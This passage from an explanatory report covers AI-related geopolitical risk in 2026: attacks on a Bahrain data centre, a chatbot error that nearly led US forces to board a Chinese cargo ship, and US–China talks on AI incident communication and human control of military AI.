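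Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes the attacks as part of a much wider retaliation against American bases and civilian infrastructure across the region. The attacks show that private ownership does not protect a data centre when its owner's government is at war, and that cheap weapons can disable one.

The attacks are poor evidence that states would go to war to stop AGI. The fighting had already begun for other reasons, and the stated motive was the help the Bahrain site was giving American forces, not anything it might produce later. They also do not show how the United States would respond to a strike on a data centre in peacetime, because it was already bombing Iran.

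A war over something other than AI could spread to AI projects. As armed forces rely more on AI, the data centres that run it become more attractive targets. If the United States and China fought over Taiwan, either might bomb such a site to weaken the other's armed forces. The country attacked could see this as an attempt to win the AI race and respond accordingly.

### The Chinese ship

An AI error almost caused a confrontation between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). American forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. CNN revealed the incident on September 18, citing four anonymous sources.

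An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Because the report looked like any other, commanders treated it as accurate. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced the report, and stopped the operation.

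The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. That is well short of war, so saying the mistake "almost started a war" is probably too strong. The account depends entirely on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not issued a statement about it. But those sources told CNN that similar mistakes had happened before, and that the armed forces have no common standard for catching them.

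A race to superintelligence could make such errors more common and more dangerous, though nobody in this case was trying to win or stop one. The Pentagon is hurrying to give three million staff access to AI, partly because it wants to lead in military AI. If the false report had been about a secret Chinese superintelligence project instead of a ship, officials might have thought they had no time to check it, and China would have had little chance to prove it wrong.

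### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss some of these dangers. Trump and Xi talked about AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. At a three-day summit in Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a way to communicate about AI-related incidents. China also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

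Bessent set out the American aims before the next meeting, in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and creating a direct line for warnings about serious incidents. In a case like that of the ship, American officials could use the direct line to ask about the cargo before sending anyone to seize it.

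According to Bessent, when the leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA notes that the new agreement was not in any written statement after the talks. That matters because several informal deals between the two countries collapsed in 2025 over disagreements about what they had agreed to.

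Human involvement is also a weak safeguard by itself. People took part in every stage of the ship incident. One trusted the chatbot and others trusted the report, though people eventually stopped the operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments defined which decisions humans must make. The two leaders have not published such a definition. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

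None of these agreements limits how quickly either country may develop AI, and none lets inspectors into a data centre. Writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* in June, Ferguson (2026) described the contest between the superpowers as barely controlled and saw little sign of an arms control agreement. The talks since then have made accidents a little easier to manage but have not addressed the race itself. Bessent said the Shenzhen agreement had nothing to do with competition. Verification would require both countries to open their projects to some extent, but Trump, who believes the United States is far ahead, said in September that he was "not looking to open it up" to China.
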